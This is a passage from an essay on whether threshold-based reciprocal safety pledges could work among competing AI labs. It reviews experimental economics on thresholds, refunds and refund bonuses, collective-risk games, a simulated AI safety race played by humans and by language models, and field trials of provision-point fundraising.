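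Most of these models also leave out competition between labs. They assume a contributor cares about its own payment and the total, but not about which rivals paid. Suppose, as before, that a lab's expected prize falls by r for every unit by which its effort exceeds its rivals' average. If the pledge takes effect only once all three labs have committed to 3 units, rivalry gives none of them a reason to refuse. A lab that refuses gains no lead, because the pledge then doesn't take effect and the others don't slow down either.

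A refund bonus makes unequal shares even more fragile under rivalry. A lab that contributes 5 while its rivals contribute 4 and 0 gains 1 − 3r if the agreement succeeds. If the agreement fails, the lab collects a 20 percent bonus of 1, so it prefers failure whenever r is above zero. Rivalry can also undermine an agreement that starts without every lab. If two labs contribute 4.5 each and the third stays outside, the two lose by taking part when r is above two thirds.

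Rivalry does the most damage after the pledge has started. A lab that secretly stops contributing then gains 3r in expected prize while the others are still holding back. Without a natural threshold, it also saves 3 units of effort and loses only 2 in shared benefit, so a deposit or penalty must exceed 1 + 3r to deter it.

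## Experiments on thresholds, refunds and conditional pledges

If three labs need a total effort of 9, they could in theory end up at either zero or exactly 9, and the theory gives little indication of which is more likely. Economists have studied this question in experiments, usually by giving small groups of students tokens to keep or to put towards something that benefits the whole group. The students exchange their tokens for money at the end, so they have a real financial incentive to free ride.

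The step return is the whole group's benefit from reaching the threshold divided by the contributions needed to reach it, and it makes these experiments easier to compare. In the three-lab example, 9 units of effort produce 18 units of benefit, so the step return is 2.

### Any amount, or all or nothing

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (1999) tested whether people do better when they can choose how much to give. Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 sessions at two Canadian universities, each with one group of ten students. In every round, each student received ten tokens and decided privately how many to contribute. If the total reached the threshold, all ten got the same reward, including any who had contributed nothing. Most groups played 25 rounds, with around C$28 at stake for each student.

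In some groups, each member could contribute any amount from 0 to 10 tokens, while in others, members had to contribute all 10 or none. If the total fell short of a threshold of 50 tokens, some groups got their tokens back and others lost them. The table shows the share of rounds in which groups reached the threshold, calculated from the counts for each session.

| Reward to each student | Step return | Any amount, no refund | All or nothing, no refund | Any amount, refund | All or nothing, refund |
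|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 0% | – | 28% | – |
| 11 | 2.2 | 12% | 2% | 20% | 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 13% | 44% | 32% |
| 30 | 6 | 24% | 6% | 60% | 40% |
| 40 | 8 | 48% | 32% | – | – |
| 85 | 17 | – | 92% | – | – |

Groups whose members could give any amount did better in all seven comparisons. Cadsby and Maynes think this is because these groups had an obvious fair solution, everyone giving 5 tokens. In the all-or-nothing game, five students had to give everything and the other five nothing to reach the threshold exactly, and students who couldn't talk to each other had no good way to decide who would give. In the groups that could give any amount and ended up near the threshold, about two thirds of the students began by contributing an equal share or close to it.

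Each figure in the table comes from only one to three groups, and groups playing by the same rules could behave very differently, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. With a reward of 30 and no refund, one graded group succeeded in 11 rounds and another in only one. In the less successful group, one student never contributed and another averaged 0.36 tokens a round.

After allowing for rewards and refunds, Cadsby and Maynes estimate that graded choice raised a group's average total by 11 tokens and its number of successes by 0.64 in the last five rounds. Both estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss that level on the more usual two-tailed test.

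The benefit of graded choice may also depend on how many contributors the threshold requires. If three labs can each make an effort of 3 or none, and the threshold is 9, the all-or-nothing game also has an obvious fair solution, which is for all three to contribute. Graded effort seems more likely to help when the threshold can be met without every lab, since the labs can then share the work instead of arguing about who is excused.

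### Benefit relative to cost

The step return had a larger effect than the choice between graded and all-or-nothing contributions. The all-or-nothing group with a step return of 17 succeeded in 23 of 25 rounds. The two graded groups with a step return of 1.5 and no refund never succeeded, although each student would have gained 2.5 tokens a round if all had given an equal share. Other threshold experiments have also found that people contribute more when the step return is higher, making this one of the field's better-established results.

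Standard theory doesn't predict this, because giving an equal share is an equilibrium whenever the step return is above 1. But a student who is unsure what the others will give needs a larger reward to justify the risk. Without a refund, contributing 5 tokens for a reward of 7.5 is worthwhile only if the chance that those tokens will decide whether the group reaches the threshold is more than 67 percent. For a reward of 40, the chance only has to exceed 12.5 percent. In general, it has to exceed 1 divided by the step return, which is 50 percent in the three-lab example.

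The size of the stakes for frontier labs is not in itself a reason for optimism. A lab has far more to gain from safety than a student has from one of these games, but its contribution would also cost far more. If the benefit and the cost both rise a millionfold, the step return stays the same.

The step return also helps explain some apparently conflicting results from older experiments. Suleiman and Rapoport found in 1992 that groups succeeded less often when the threshold was higher. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found in 1989 that a higher threshold made no apparent difference in the later rounds and that, with refunds, groups did better at higher thresholds. As Cadsby and Maynes point out, Suleiman and Rapoport kept the reward fixed, so a higher threshold left less to gain, whereas in the 1989 experiment the reward grew with the threshold.

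Cadsby and Maynes raised the threshold while keeping each student's net gain from success the same. Higher thresholds reduced contributions relative to the amount needed when there was no refund, but made no significant difference when there was one, presumably because a higher threshold no longer gave students more to lose.

### Refunds and near misses

Without refunds, groups' contributions tended to move towards either the threshold or zero. Twelve of Cadsby and Maynes's groups played the graded game with a threshold of 50 and no refund. By the last five rounds, four of them were averaging between 48 and 51 tokens, while five were averaging about 10 or less. All four groups that had refunds were averaging between 48 and 54.

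The difference is larger at a threshold of 75. In the last five rounds, the three groups without refunds averaged 2, 31 and 4 tokens, and the four with refunds averaged between 65 and 76.

A group can come very close to a threshold and still get nothing. One group, with a threshold of 50 and a reward of 7.5, averaged 49.2 tokens in its last five rounds but reached 50 in only two of them. The four groups with refunds and a threshold of 75 succeeded in only 24 of their 100 rounds, compared with 6 of 75 for the groups without refunds. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that a refund keeps people from giving up when others try to get away with giving less, although it doesn't stop those others from trying.

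In theory, a group whose members are promised refunds can get stuck at a total so low that nobody would gain by making up the difference alone. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) reports this in only 2 of 300 group decisions, so the problem seems less serious in practice. In almost every other round that failed, at least one person would have gained by giving more. Labs that fell slightly short in a negotiation could keep talking, which the students in the experiment could not do.

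*No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) reports a smaller effect in a more recent experiment. Automatic refunds raised average contributions only weakly in a game that combines a threshold with benefits that grow steadily as people contribute. This may be because a contribution in such a game isn't entirely wasted if the group misses the threshold, so people have less need of a refund. Risk-averse people generally contributed less, but when a refund was possible, more risk-tolerant people cut back relative to risk-averse people.

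Jacobson and Spraggon also tried letting people decide afterwards whether to take their money back, and this did relatively poorly. The difference could matter for a pledge among labs. If the pledge doesn't start until enough labs have joined, it protects them automatically. If it starts at once and lets any lab leave when too few others have joined, each lab has to decide whether to leave, and its rivals have to guess what it will decide.

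### When contributions exceed the threshold

Marks and Croson mainly studied what happens to contributions above the threshold. They ran twelve groups of five students for 25 rounds each, and all the groups had refunds. Each student had 55 tokens a round, worth one cent each, and received 50 cents if the group contributed at least 125 tokens. The step return was therefore 2, as in the three-lab example.

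Four groups lost any excess, and another four got it back in proportion to what each student had contributed. In the last four, the excess added to the shared benefit, with each extra one-cent token worth 0.4 cents to every group member.

Groups reached the threshold slightly more than half the time, whether contributions above it were lost, rebated proportionally or used to produce further benefits. When the excess produced further benefits, average contributions were significantly higher but also much less steady. Marks and Croson suggest that a generous round encouraged people to hold back in the next one. About 51 percent of individual contributions were exactly 25 tokens, an equal share, when the excess was lost, compared with 28 percent when it was rebated and 7 percent when it produced further benefits.

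Extra safety effort by labs would probably still be useful beyond any threshold, so the third rule is closest to their situation. On this evidence, we might expect labs to make more effort in total, but not to reach the threshold more often.

Marks and Croson also use the rebate rule to explain another disagreement between early studies. Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, found strong support for the theory that groups with refunds will provide a shared good efficiently. Their groups of five contributed exactly the amount needed in 54 percent of rounds, and lost any excess. In the most comparable sessions run by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker, where the excess was useful, groups hit the threshold exactly only 3 percent of the time. (They could also succeed by going over it.)

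The rebate rule may not be the whole explanation, because the payoffs that Cadsby and Maynes describe for the 1989 experiment imply a step return of only 1.2 at the threshold, which would make cooperation difficult under any rule. Cadsby and Maynes also worried that groups in Bagnoli and McKee's experiment could compare contributions and compete, since several groups played at once. Such competition is a flaw in an experiment, but it might be useful in a pledge if labs competed over who was doing more for safety.

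### Whether it helps to add a threshold

These comparisons are all between threshold games, so they don't show whether a group is better off with a threshold than without one. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2009) reports an experiment on this question in which people played only once. Coordination often failed. Thresholds that the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best and often made things worse, across a range of threshold levels and refund rates.

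The three-lab example shows how a threshold can do harm. Suppose two labs each make an effort of 3 and the third makes none. Without a threshold, their 6 units are worth 4 to each lab, or 12 in total. With a threshold of 9, the same effort achieves nothing. People often contribute something even when theory predicts that they won't, and with a threshold those contributions are wasted if the total falls short.

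Groups that play repeatedly can learn. Only 2 of Cadsby and Maynes's 12 graded groups with a threshold of 50 and no refund averaged at least 50 tokens over their first five rounds, so most would have looked like failures if they had stopped then. The four comparable groups with refunds succeeded in 35 percent of their first 20 rounds and 50 percent of the last five, though four groups is a small sample.

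Labs negotiating a pledge would be somewhere in between. They won't get 25 attempts at preventing the same disaster, but they can exchange drafts and ask each other questions before committing. The one-shot result is still a reason to be careful about writing a threshold into an agreement where none exists naturally. With a fallback, such as a smaller set of commitments that takes effect when the main target is out of reach, the labs need not end up with nothing if the larger agreement fails.

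### Paying people when a project fails

Cason and Zubrickas first tested refund bonuses in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), using a game in which everyone contributes at the same time. Participants responded to the bonuses roughly as theory predicts. They didn't always choose the best option, but they chose better options more often than worse ones, a pattern economists often see.

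The later experiment by Cason and colleagues was closer to real crowdfunding. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project, and could see every contribution as it came in. Each student had a private value for the project between 20 and 100, so the average step return was 2. If the project failed, everyone got a refund and, on some projects, a bonus. The table compares the main versions.

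| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average bonuses paid per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 10% of contributions in the first minute | 48.9% | 58 | 9 |
| 3 to anyone who gave at least 30 | 50.0% | 35 | 10 |
| 6 to anyone who gave at least 30 | 63.3% | 37 | 15 |
| 20% of all contributions | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of contributions in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

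Both 20 percent bonuses raised the success rate significantly, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. More students also contributed when there was a bonus. In projects that failed, 22 percent of students had given nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8 percent when there was a 20 percent bonus.

These figures may overstate what a bonus would do for a single agreement. The students always chose between two projects with different bonus rules, so a bonus on one could have drawn money away from the other. They were much more likely to make their first contribution to a project with an early bonus than to one with no bonus. But Cason and colleagues controlled for the competing project's rules and found that these usually made no significant difference.

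Projects failed often enough for the sponsor's cost to matter, although in theory the sponsor never has to pay. Averaged over successes and failures, the 20 percent bonus cost about 7 percent of the target, or about 4 percent if it covered only contributions made in the first minute. If three labs needed to contribute $9 billion and failed as often as the student groups did, a sponsor should expect to pay about $640 million for the full bonus or $380 million for the first-minute bonus.

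The early bonus was cheaper partly because it changed when people contributed. With a 20 percent bonus available throughout, 94 percent of projects got close enough to the target for one student to gain by paying the rest. Half of those reached that point with 10 seconds or less to go. With the early bonus, the median project reached it 62 seconds before the deadline. The students also kept contributing in the second minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus.

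The chance of success fell by nearly one percentage point with each round in all versions of the game, as students learned to wait for someone else to pay. Labs facing a signing deadline could learn to do the same.

All of these projects were worth funding. The labs' choice might be more like the one in a newer experiment by the same three economists. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a game about assembling assets that are worth more together, as when a developer needs several neighbouring plots of land. Each owner accepts or refuses an offer for their asset, and the sale goes ahead only if enough owners accept. An owner who refuses can earn more if the others accept, just as a lab may prefer a pledge that binds only its rivals.

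The owners in effect make a reciprocal pledge with a participation threshold. In the second half of the sessions, the total number of sales was 35 percent higher when owners who accepted were promised a bonus if the deal failed, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. A modest change in each party's willingness to accept can have a large effect on the joint result. If two parties must both accept and each independently does so half the time, they succeed 25 percent of the time. If each becomes 35 percent more likely to accept, their success rate rises to 46 percent.

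Bonuses worked in games with very different rules, which is encouraging. But Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas ran these experiments between them, and two of the three invented the mechanism, so results from other researchers would be stronger evidence.

### People who give if others give

A reciprocal pledge would need less enforcement if the parties were inclined to match one another anyway, and many people are. Cason and colleagues cite a review by Thöni and Volk that covers a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr and 17 replications. In these studies, 62 percent of contributors were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more if others gave more. Because this finding draws on 18 studies, it is much firmer than the results on graded choice or bonuses.

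Conditional cooperation also seems to affect whether groups reach a threshold. On projects without a bonus, successful groups raised an average of 209 of the 300 dollars in the first minute, while unsuccessful groups raised 129. Students were significantly less likely to give anything in the second minute if the others in their group had given little in the first.

Simple self-interest doesn't obviously explain this. Cason and colleagues show that if people respond only to the remaining payoffs, early contributions should not make success more likely, because a contributor who will get a refund has not yet lost anything. They conclude that students treated early contributions as a sign of how much free riding to expect. This is plausible, but some groups may just have had more cooperative members, who would have given more in both halves.

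A pledge that needs everyone can fail even if most contributors are conditional cooperators. If we picked three of these contributors at random, the chance that all three were conditional cooperators would be about 24 percent, and for five it would be about 9 percent. Lab leaders may behave differently from students. They answer to investors and boards, which might make them less willing to give up an advantage out of fairness. But they also know a great deal about each other, so they may be better at judging who will reciprocate.

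Early contributions, which a simultaneous pledge does not allow, might also help. A lab that took a visible precaution before asking its rivals to sign would give them better evidence of its intentions than it would by only promising to act if they did. However, it would give up any refund on that first step.

### From students to labs

Having few labs probably helps, but these experiments are only weak evidence of this. With refunds and a step return of about 2, groups of five succeeded slightly more than half the time in Marks and Croson's experiment, while groups of ten succeeded 43.5 percent of the time in Cason and colleagues' and 20 percent in Cadsby and Maynes's. The three games also differed in other ways, including what people knew about each other, and the 20 percent figure comes from a single group. Cason and colleagues note that groups of ten can have as much trouble cooperating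 efficiently as groups of 40 or 100, so small size may help only when groups are very small.

Inequality could cause more trouble among labs than among students. Cadsby and Maynes gave all participants the same number of tokens and the same reward, yet groups that had reached the threshold often abandoned the arrangement, especially if some members contributed more than others. Suppose three labs have 100, 60 and 20 units of compute and need to give up 18 between them. They could each give up 6 units, or 10 percent, which would be 10, 6 and 2. Both rules sound fair, but the largest and smallest labs will disagree about which is fairer.

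People can agree to fund a project even when they benefit from it unequally. In the crowdfunding game, students who valued a project 10 dollars more than other students did gave about 4 dollars more to it. The 20 percent bonus on all contributions also made the students' final earnings significantly more equal, as the theory predicts.

Players in the crowdfunding game could not withdraw money after pledging it, so the results, like the theory, are little help in judging whether a lab would keep a pledge after it took effect.

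The students also weren't competing with one another for anything else. In the earlier example, rivalry of strength r raised a lab's loss per unit of effort from 1 to 1 + r. If a lab can't recover its effort when the total falls short of the threshold, rivalry has the same effect on its incentives as dividing the step return by 1 + r.

We can use this to roughly guess how rivalry would have changed Cadsby and Maynes's results for graded contributions without refunds. If r were 1, a step return of 8 would be no better than one of 4, and the success rate would fall from 48 to 20 percent. An r of about 0.5 would be enough to reduce a step return of 2.2 to 1.5, where groups never succeeded.

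## Experiments with shared disasters and simulated AI races

In the experiments described so far, a group that missed its threshold went without a benefit. A frontier lab that neglects safety could also make both itself and its rivals lose what they already have. Researchers have built this kind of shared disaster into laboratory games, mostly to study climate negotiations, and a few have run games framed as AI races.

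### Paying to avoid a disaster

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the best-known of these games in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players each start with €40, and in each of ten rounds a player can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever money they have left. If the fund falls short, they lose all of that money with a probability they know in advance.

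When that probability was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 percent one group did, and at 10 percent none did.

The failures at a 10 percent risk were reasonable. An equal share of the target costs a player €20 and leaves €20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 90 percent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €36 on average. At a 50 percent risk, contributing nothing is worth €20 on average, the same as reaching the target. A group clearly gains by reaching the target only at a 90 percent risk, where contributing nothing is worth €4 on average. Half of the groups still failed at that risk.

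Groups do better if they can communicate. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, used a similar game in which each player proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution before the first and sixth rounds. Neither announcement was binding. A group that fell short was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money, the same average loss as in the 90 percent version of the original game. Every group that knew the threshold reached it.

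Pledges can also help when players start from unequal positions. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, the software made three players contribute the maximum and three contribute nothing, which left the non-contributors richer. Without communication, the rich players kept contributing much less than the poor ones. When players could make non-binding pledges, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and groups avoided the disaster far more often.

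Inequality can still produce an unfair division of the work, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* found in an experiment where players started with different sums, between €20 and €60.

### When nobody is sure how much is enough

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared uncertainty about the damage with uncertainty about the threshold. In groups of ten, 400 students made non-binding proposals and pledges, then played the game once. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A group had only 100 cheap chips, so it needed at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss.

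Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both its size and the threshold. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but not the exact loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth still had a 93 percent chance of suffering it. When both were uncertain, only three of ten groups reduced the risk at all, and none reduced it below 80 percent.

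These results fit Barrett's theory, in which a wide range of possible thresholds means that each player gains too little from contributing slightly more. The success of the groups that knew the threshold is more surprising, because in Cadsby and Maynes's experiment, groups of the same size without a refund succeeded in no more than a fifth of rounds, even at a step return of 4. The groups here had no refund either, and their step return was about 2.5, leaving aside the €0.05 that each chip earned. Communication probably explains much of the difference, though people may also try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

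Barrett and Dannenberg then tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). An expensive chip costs €1 and earns its contributor €0.05, so it is worth contributing only if it reduces the expected loss by at least €0.95. With €15 at stake, it does so if the range is no more than 15.8 chips wide. The table shows the results for ranges narrower and wider than this, including those from the two comparable sets of groups in the first experiment.

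| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 151 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 151 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 154 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 | 18% |

When the threshold was between 145 and 155, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of escaping. When it was between 140 and 160, no group reached even 140. Cooperation therefore collapsed about where the theory predicted, although contributions never fell to the predicted level of zero.

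As the range of possible thresholds widened, the students pledged slightly more but contributed much less. When the range was 140 to 160, a group that kept to the average pledge would have had about an even chance of avoiding the loss. Students who knew the threshold would have lost €15 by breaking a pledge, so they probably didn't keep their pledges just because they were more honest. The same may be true of labs, in which case we could predict little about how much they will do from how much they promise.

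Even with a known threshold, one person can make a group fail. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student gave much less than they had pledged.

The 15.8-chip limit would have doubled if the students had stood to lose €30 instead of €15. We therefore can't use it to work out how precisely labs would have to know their own threshold. Labs could tolerate more uncertainty if their stakes are larger relative to the cost of safety effort.

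An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold for disaster than with no threshold. This seems to conflict with Rauchdobler and colleagues' finding that imposed thresholds often made things worse. The results may differ because a threshold for disaster adds a penalty for doing too little, whereas a threshold for funding a project can make small contributions worthless. The added penalty also raises the stakes, so Barrett and Dannenberg's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

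### Unknown odds and expensive targets

Players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues also tested ambiguity, where players know neither the threshold nor the probability of each possible value. Ambiguity did more harm than uncertainty with known odds. It is also closer to the labs' position, because nobody can give reliable odds on how much safety effort will be enough.

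Early and credible commitments helped groups cope. The working-paper version, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, adds that it helped if players signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. Since players chose whether to send these signals, the groups that sent them may already have been more cooperative.

Hurlstone and colleagues examined what happens if uncertainty about the threshold shrinks partway through. Groups of six began knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range did not help. Groups given the narrower range were more than twice as likely to avoid disaster as groups that received no news, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

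Their newer experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, complicates the earlier findings. It was larger, with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and if a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of what they had left.

| Threshold | Total used as the benchmark | Groups that reached it |
|---|---|---|
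| Exactly 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 28% |

At the lower level, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because their range was narrower than in similar earlier experiments. At the higher level, more than a third of groups failed even though they knew exactly what they needed to do.

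The higher target was much less attractive. Players who shared a target of 100 equally would each keep 20 tokens, compared with 4 if nobody contributed. With a target of 150, they would keep only 10. So labs that know where the threshold is may still not cooperate if reaching it would use up most of what they hope to protect.

Groups also made pledges before the first and sixth rounds. The first pledges did not reliably predict what a group would contribute, but the second did, probably because players had by then seen how the others behaved. This is a reason for labs to renew their pledges instead of relying on one initial promise.

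### People in a simulated AI race

In all of these games, players who contribute less than the others save money but win nothing from the other players. Fernández Domingos and Han instead studied a contest with no shared disaster. They recruited people online, and 340 completed a two-player game based on the race model of Han and colleagues.

As in that model, each player's company is SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. An unsafe round earns more and moves the company one and a half steps instead of one. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races last nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the two companies tie, they share the prize.

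The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser faces no such risk, and one company's setback does not harm the other.

From the second round on, players chose SAFE 36 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 44 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare 60 with 90 percent, and they found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent version later, and players in it chose SAFE significantly less often. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how safely they played.

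The rules may partly explain why a higher maximum risk didn't make people safer. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. A rival who is also always safe expects 59 points. A rival who is unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even at the 90 percent maximum, that rival's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so they expect about 99 points. A player can gain a lot by being slightly unsafe, and the maximum risk matters much less to that player than to one who is unsafe in every round.

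People responded more clearly to their rivals' choices. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. This resembles the conditional cooperation seen in other experiments, and it suggests that labs could start cutting corners when they see another lab do so. But the researchers had not set out to test this, and they warn against reading it as a causal effect.

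The evidence is weaker for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes people act unsafely. When both players had just acted safely, the one behind was more likely to act unsafely next, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe.

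### Language models in the same race

Running games with people is slow and expensive, so language models would be useful substitutes if they could take people's place. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player race and compared them with the human players. The table shows how often each chose UNSAFE in the first five rounds.

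| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People and the models differed more than their averages suggest. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three in 95 percent of its races, and the two Claude models nearly always followed one of two. Claude Opus 5 almost always made the unsafe choice when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people's behaviour changed only slightly.

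GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the human players, but it didn't behave like them. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it helped little in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices. A researcher who checked only the average could easily have concluded that the model was a good substitute for people.

The models' choices also depended heavily on how the prompt described them. For the models tested on this, changing the description from a very cautious company executive to one very willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players' own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

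Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs and prompt length changed with the number of companies.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better or worse.

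Pham and colleagues conclude that models should not replace human participants. If researchers used copies of one model to simulate labs negotiating a pledge, they would mostly learn how that model behaves, and a different model or prompt could reverse the result. Models still seem useful for finding mistakes in an experiment's design before researchers pay people to take part.

### The missing experiment

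Neither race experiment tests a contribution threshold. Players choose between SAFE and UNSAFE in each round and can't make pledges. Each company's risk is private, so players can't combine their efforts to prevent a disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han's suggestions for future tests include commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns.

| Experiment | Effort | Contest | Who a disaster harms | Pledges |
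|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues | Any amount | No | No disaster | Binding if the total reaches the target |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 0 to 20 chips | No | Everyone | Not binding |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Safe or unsafe each round | Yes | The winner only | None |

An experiment closer to the labs' situation would combine graded effort, a contest, a shared hazard and a reciprocal pledge. Researchers could build it from Barrett and Dannenberg's game in two steps.

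Researchers could first add a reciprocal pledge to the version with a threshold between 100 and 200, where only 18 percent of students kept their word. Each student could sign a pledge to contribute all 20 chips, which would bind only if all ten signed. Each student ends up with €10 if they all sign, but loses €4 if nobody contributes. Signing should therefore appeal to a student who expects the others to contribute nothing without the pledge, but it may appeal less to one who hopes they will contribute anyway, as many students did.

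The second step would be to add a prize for the student who contributes the fewest chips, shared equally in a tie. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and all ten students are contributing 15 chips each. A student who holds back one chip saves €1 but causes the disaster. If the prize survives the disaster, that student wins all of it instead of a tenth, so holding back is profitable once the prize is more than about €15.60. If the disaster destroys the prize too, holding back is never profitable. Researchers would need to test both cases, because labs may disagree about whether the winner of an AI race could still benefit from its lead after a disaster.

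The same game could separate the effect of graded effort from that of a threshold. Some groups could choose any number of chips, and others only all or none. Half the groups of each kind would face a threshold, and the other half a risk that fell steadily with every chip. Running each version with binding and non-binding pledges, and with prizes of different sizes, would show how strong rivalry can become before pledges need a penalty to work.

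## Threshold pledges in fundraising and treaties

Fundraisers and governments have used threshold pledges for decades, with higher stakes than in experiments with students. But they usually choose their own rules, so when a pledge succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the threshold was the reason.

### Appeals with a minimum and a refund

In the 1990s, electricity companies in the United States invited customers to pay extra for renewable power. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Green Power Marketing* reports that these programmes typically attracted less than 3 percent of households, although as many as 70 percent said they were willing to pay.

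Niagara Mohawk, a company in New York State, tried a provision point mechanism. Customers could join for $6 a month. If 12,000 of them joined, they would raise $864,000 in a year, enough to plant 50,000 trees and build a renewable energy plant for 1,200 homes. If fewer joined, the company would refund their money.

*The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) describes a field trial in which interviewers phoned households in the Buffalo area and offered to enrol them. Of the 142 people who completed the interview, 29 (20.4 percent) signed up. The rate was 16.2 percent among everyone the interviewers reached. When the company relied on bill inserts and brochures, fewer than 3.3 percent of the customers it contacted signed up.

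Much of this difference probably came from the phone call, since none of the 142 people remembered hearing about the programme before. Rose and colleagues also cite a study of customers who knew about a green electricity programme with no threshold, of whom 5.6 to 10 percent joined. That is a fairer comparison, but the programmes differed in other ways, and the Buffalo trial had no control group.

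When interviewers asked people about the rules, 46 percent said the refund made them more interested and 9 percent said it made them less interested. For the minimum level of participation, the figures were about 16 percent and 27 percent. People who liked the minimum were significantly more likely to sign up, and Rose and colleagues conclude that it increased participation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the minimum put off more people than it attracted, and those who liked it may already have been keener on the programme.

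Niagara Mohawk ran into financial trouble and suspended the programme before collecting any money. In a similar programme in Traverse City, 200 customers paid for a windmill, and only about 5 percent of those who signed up backed out. This suggests that most of the Buffalo sign-ups were probably sincere.

With 12,000 customers needed, no household could expect its own $6 to determine the outcome. The trial is therefore a poor guide to a pledge among three labs, where any one lab could make the pledge fail.

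List and Lucking-Reiley ran a better-controlled test, reported in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). They wrote to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a university research centre that wanted to buy computers costing $3,000 each. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy one computer. The letters varied how much of the price the centre already had ("seed money") and whether it would refund donations if the group fell short.

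| Seed money | Amount still needed | Raised without refund | Raised with refund | Households that gave, without refund | Households that gave, with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.4% | 8.0% |

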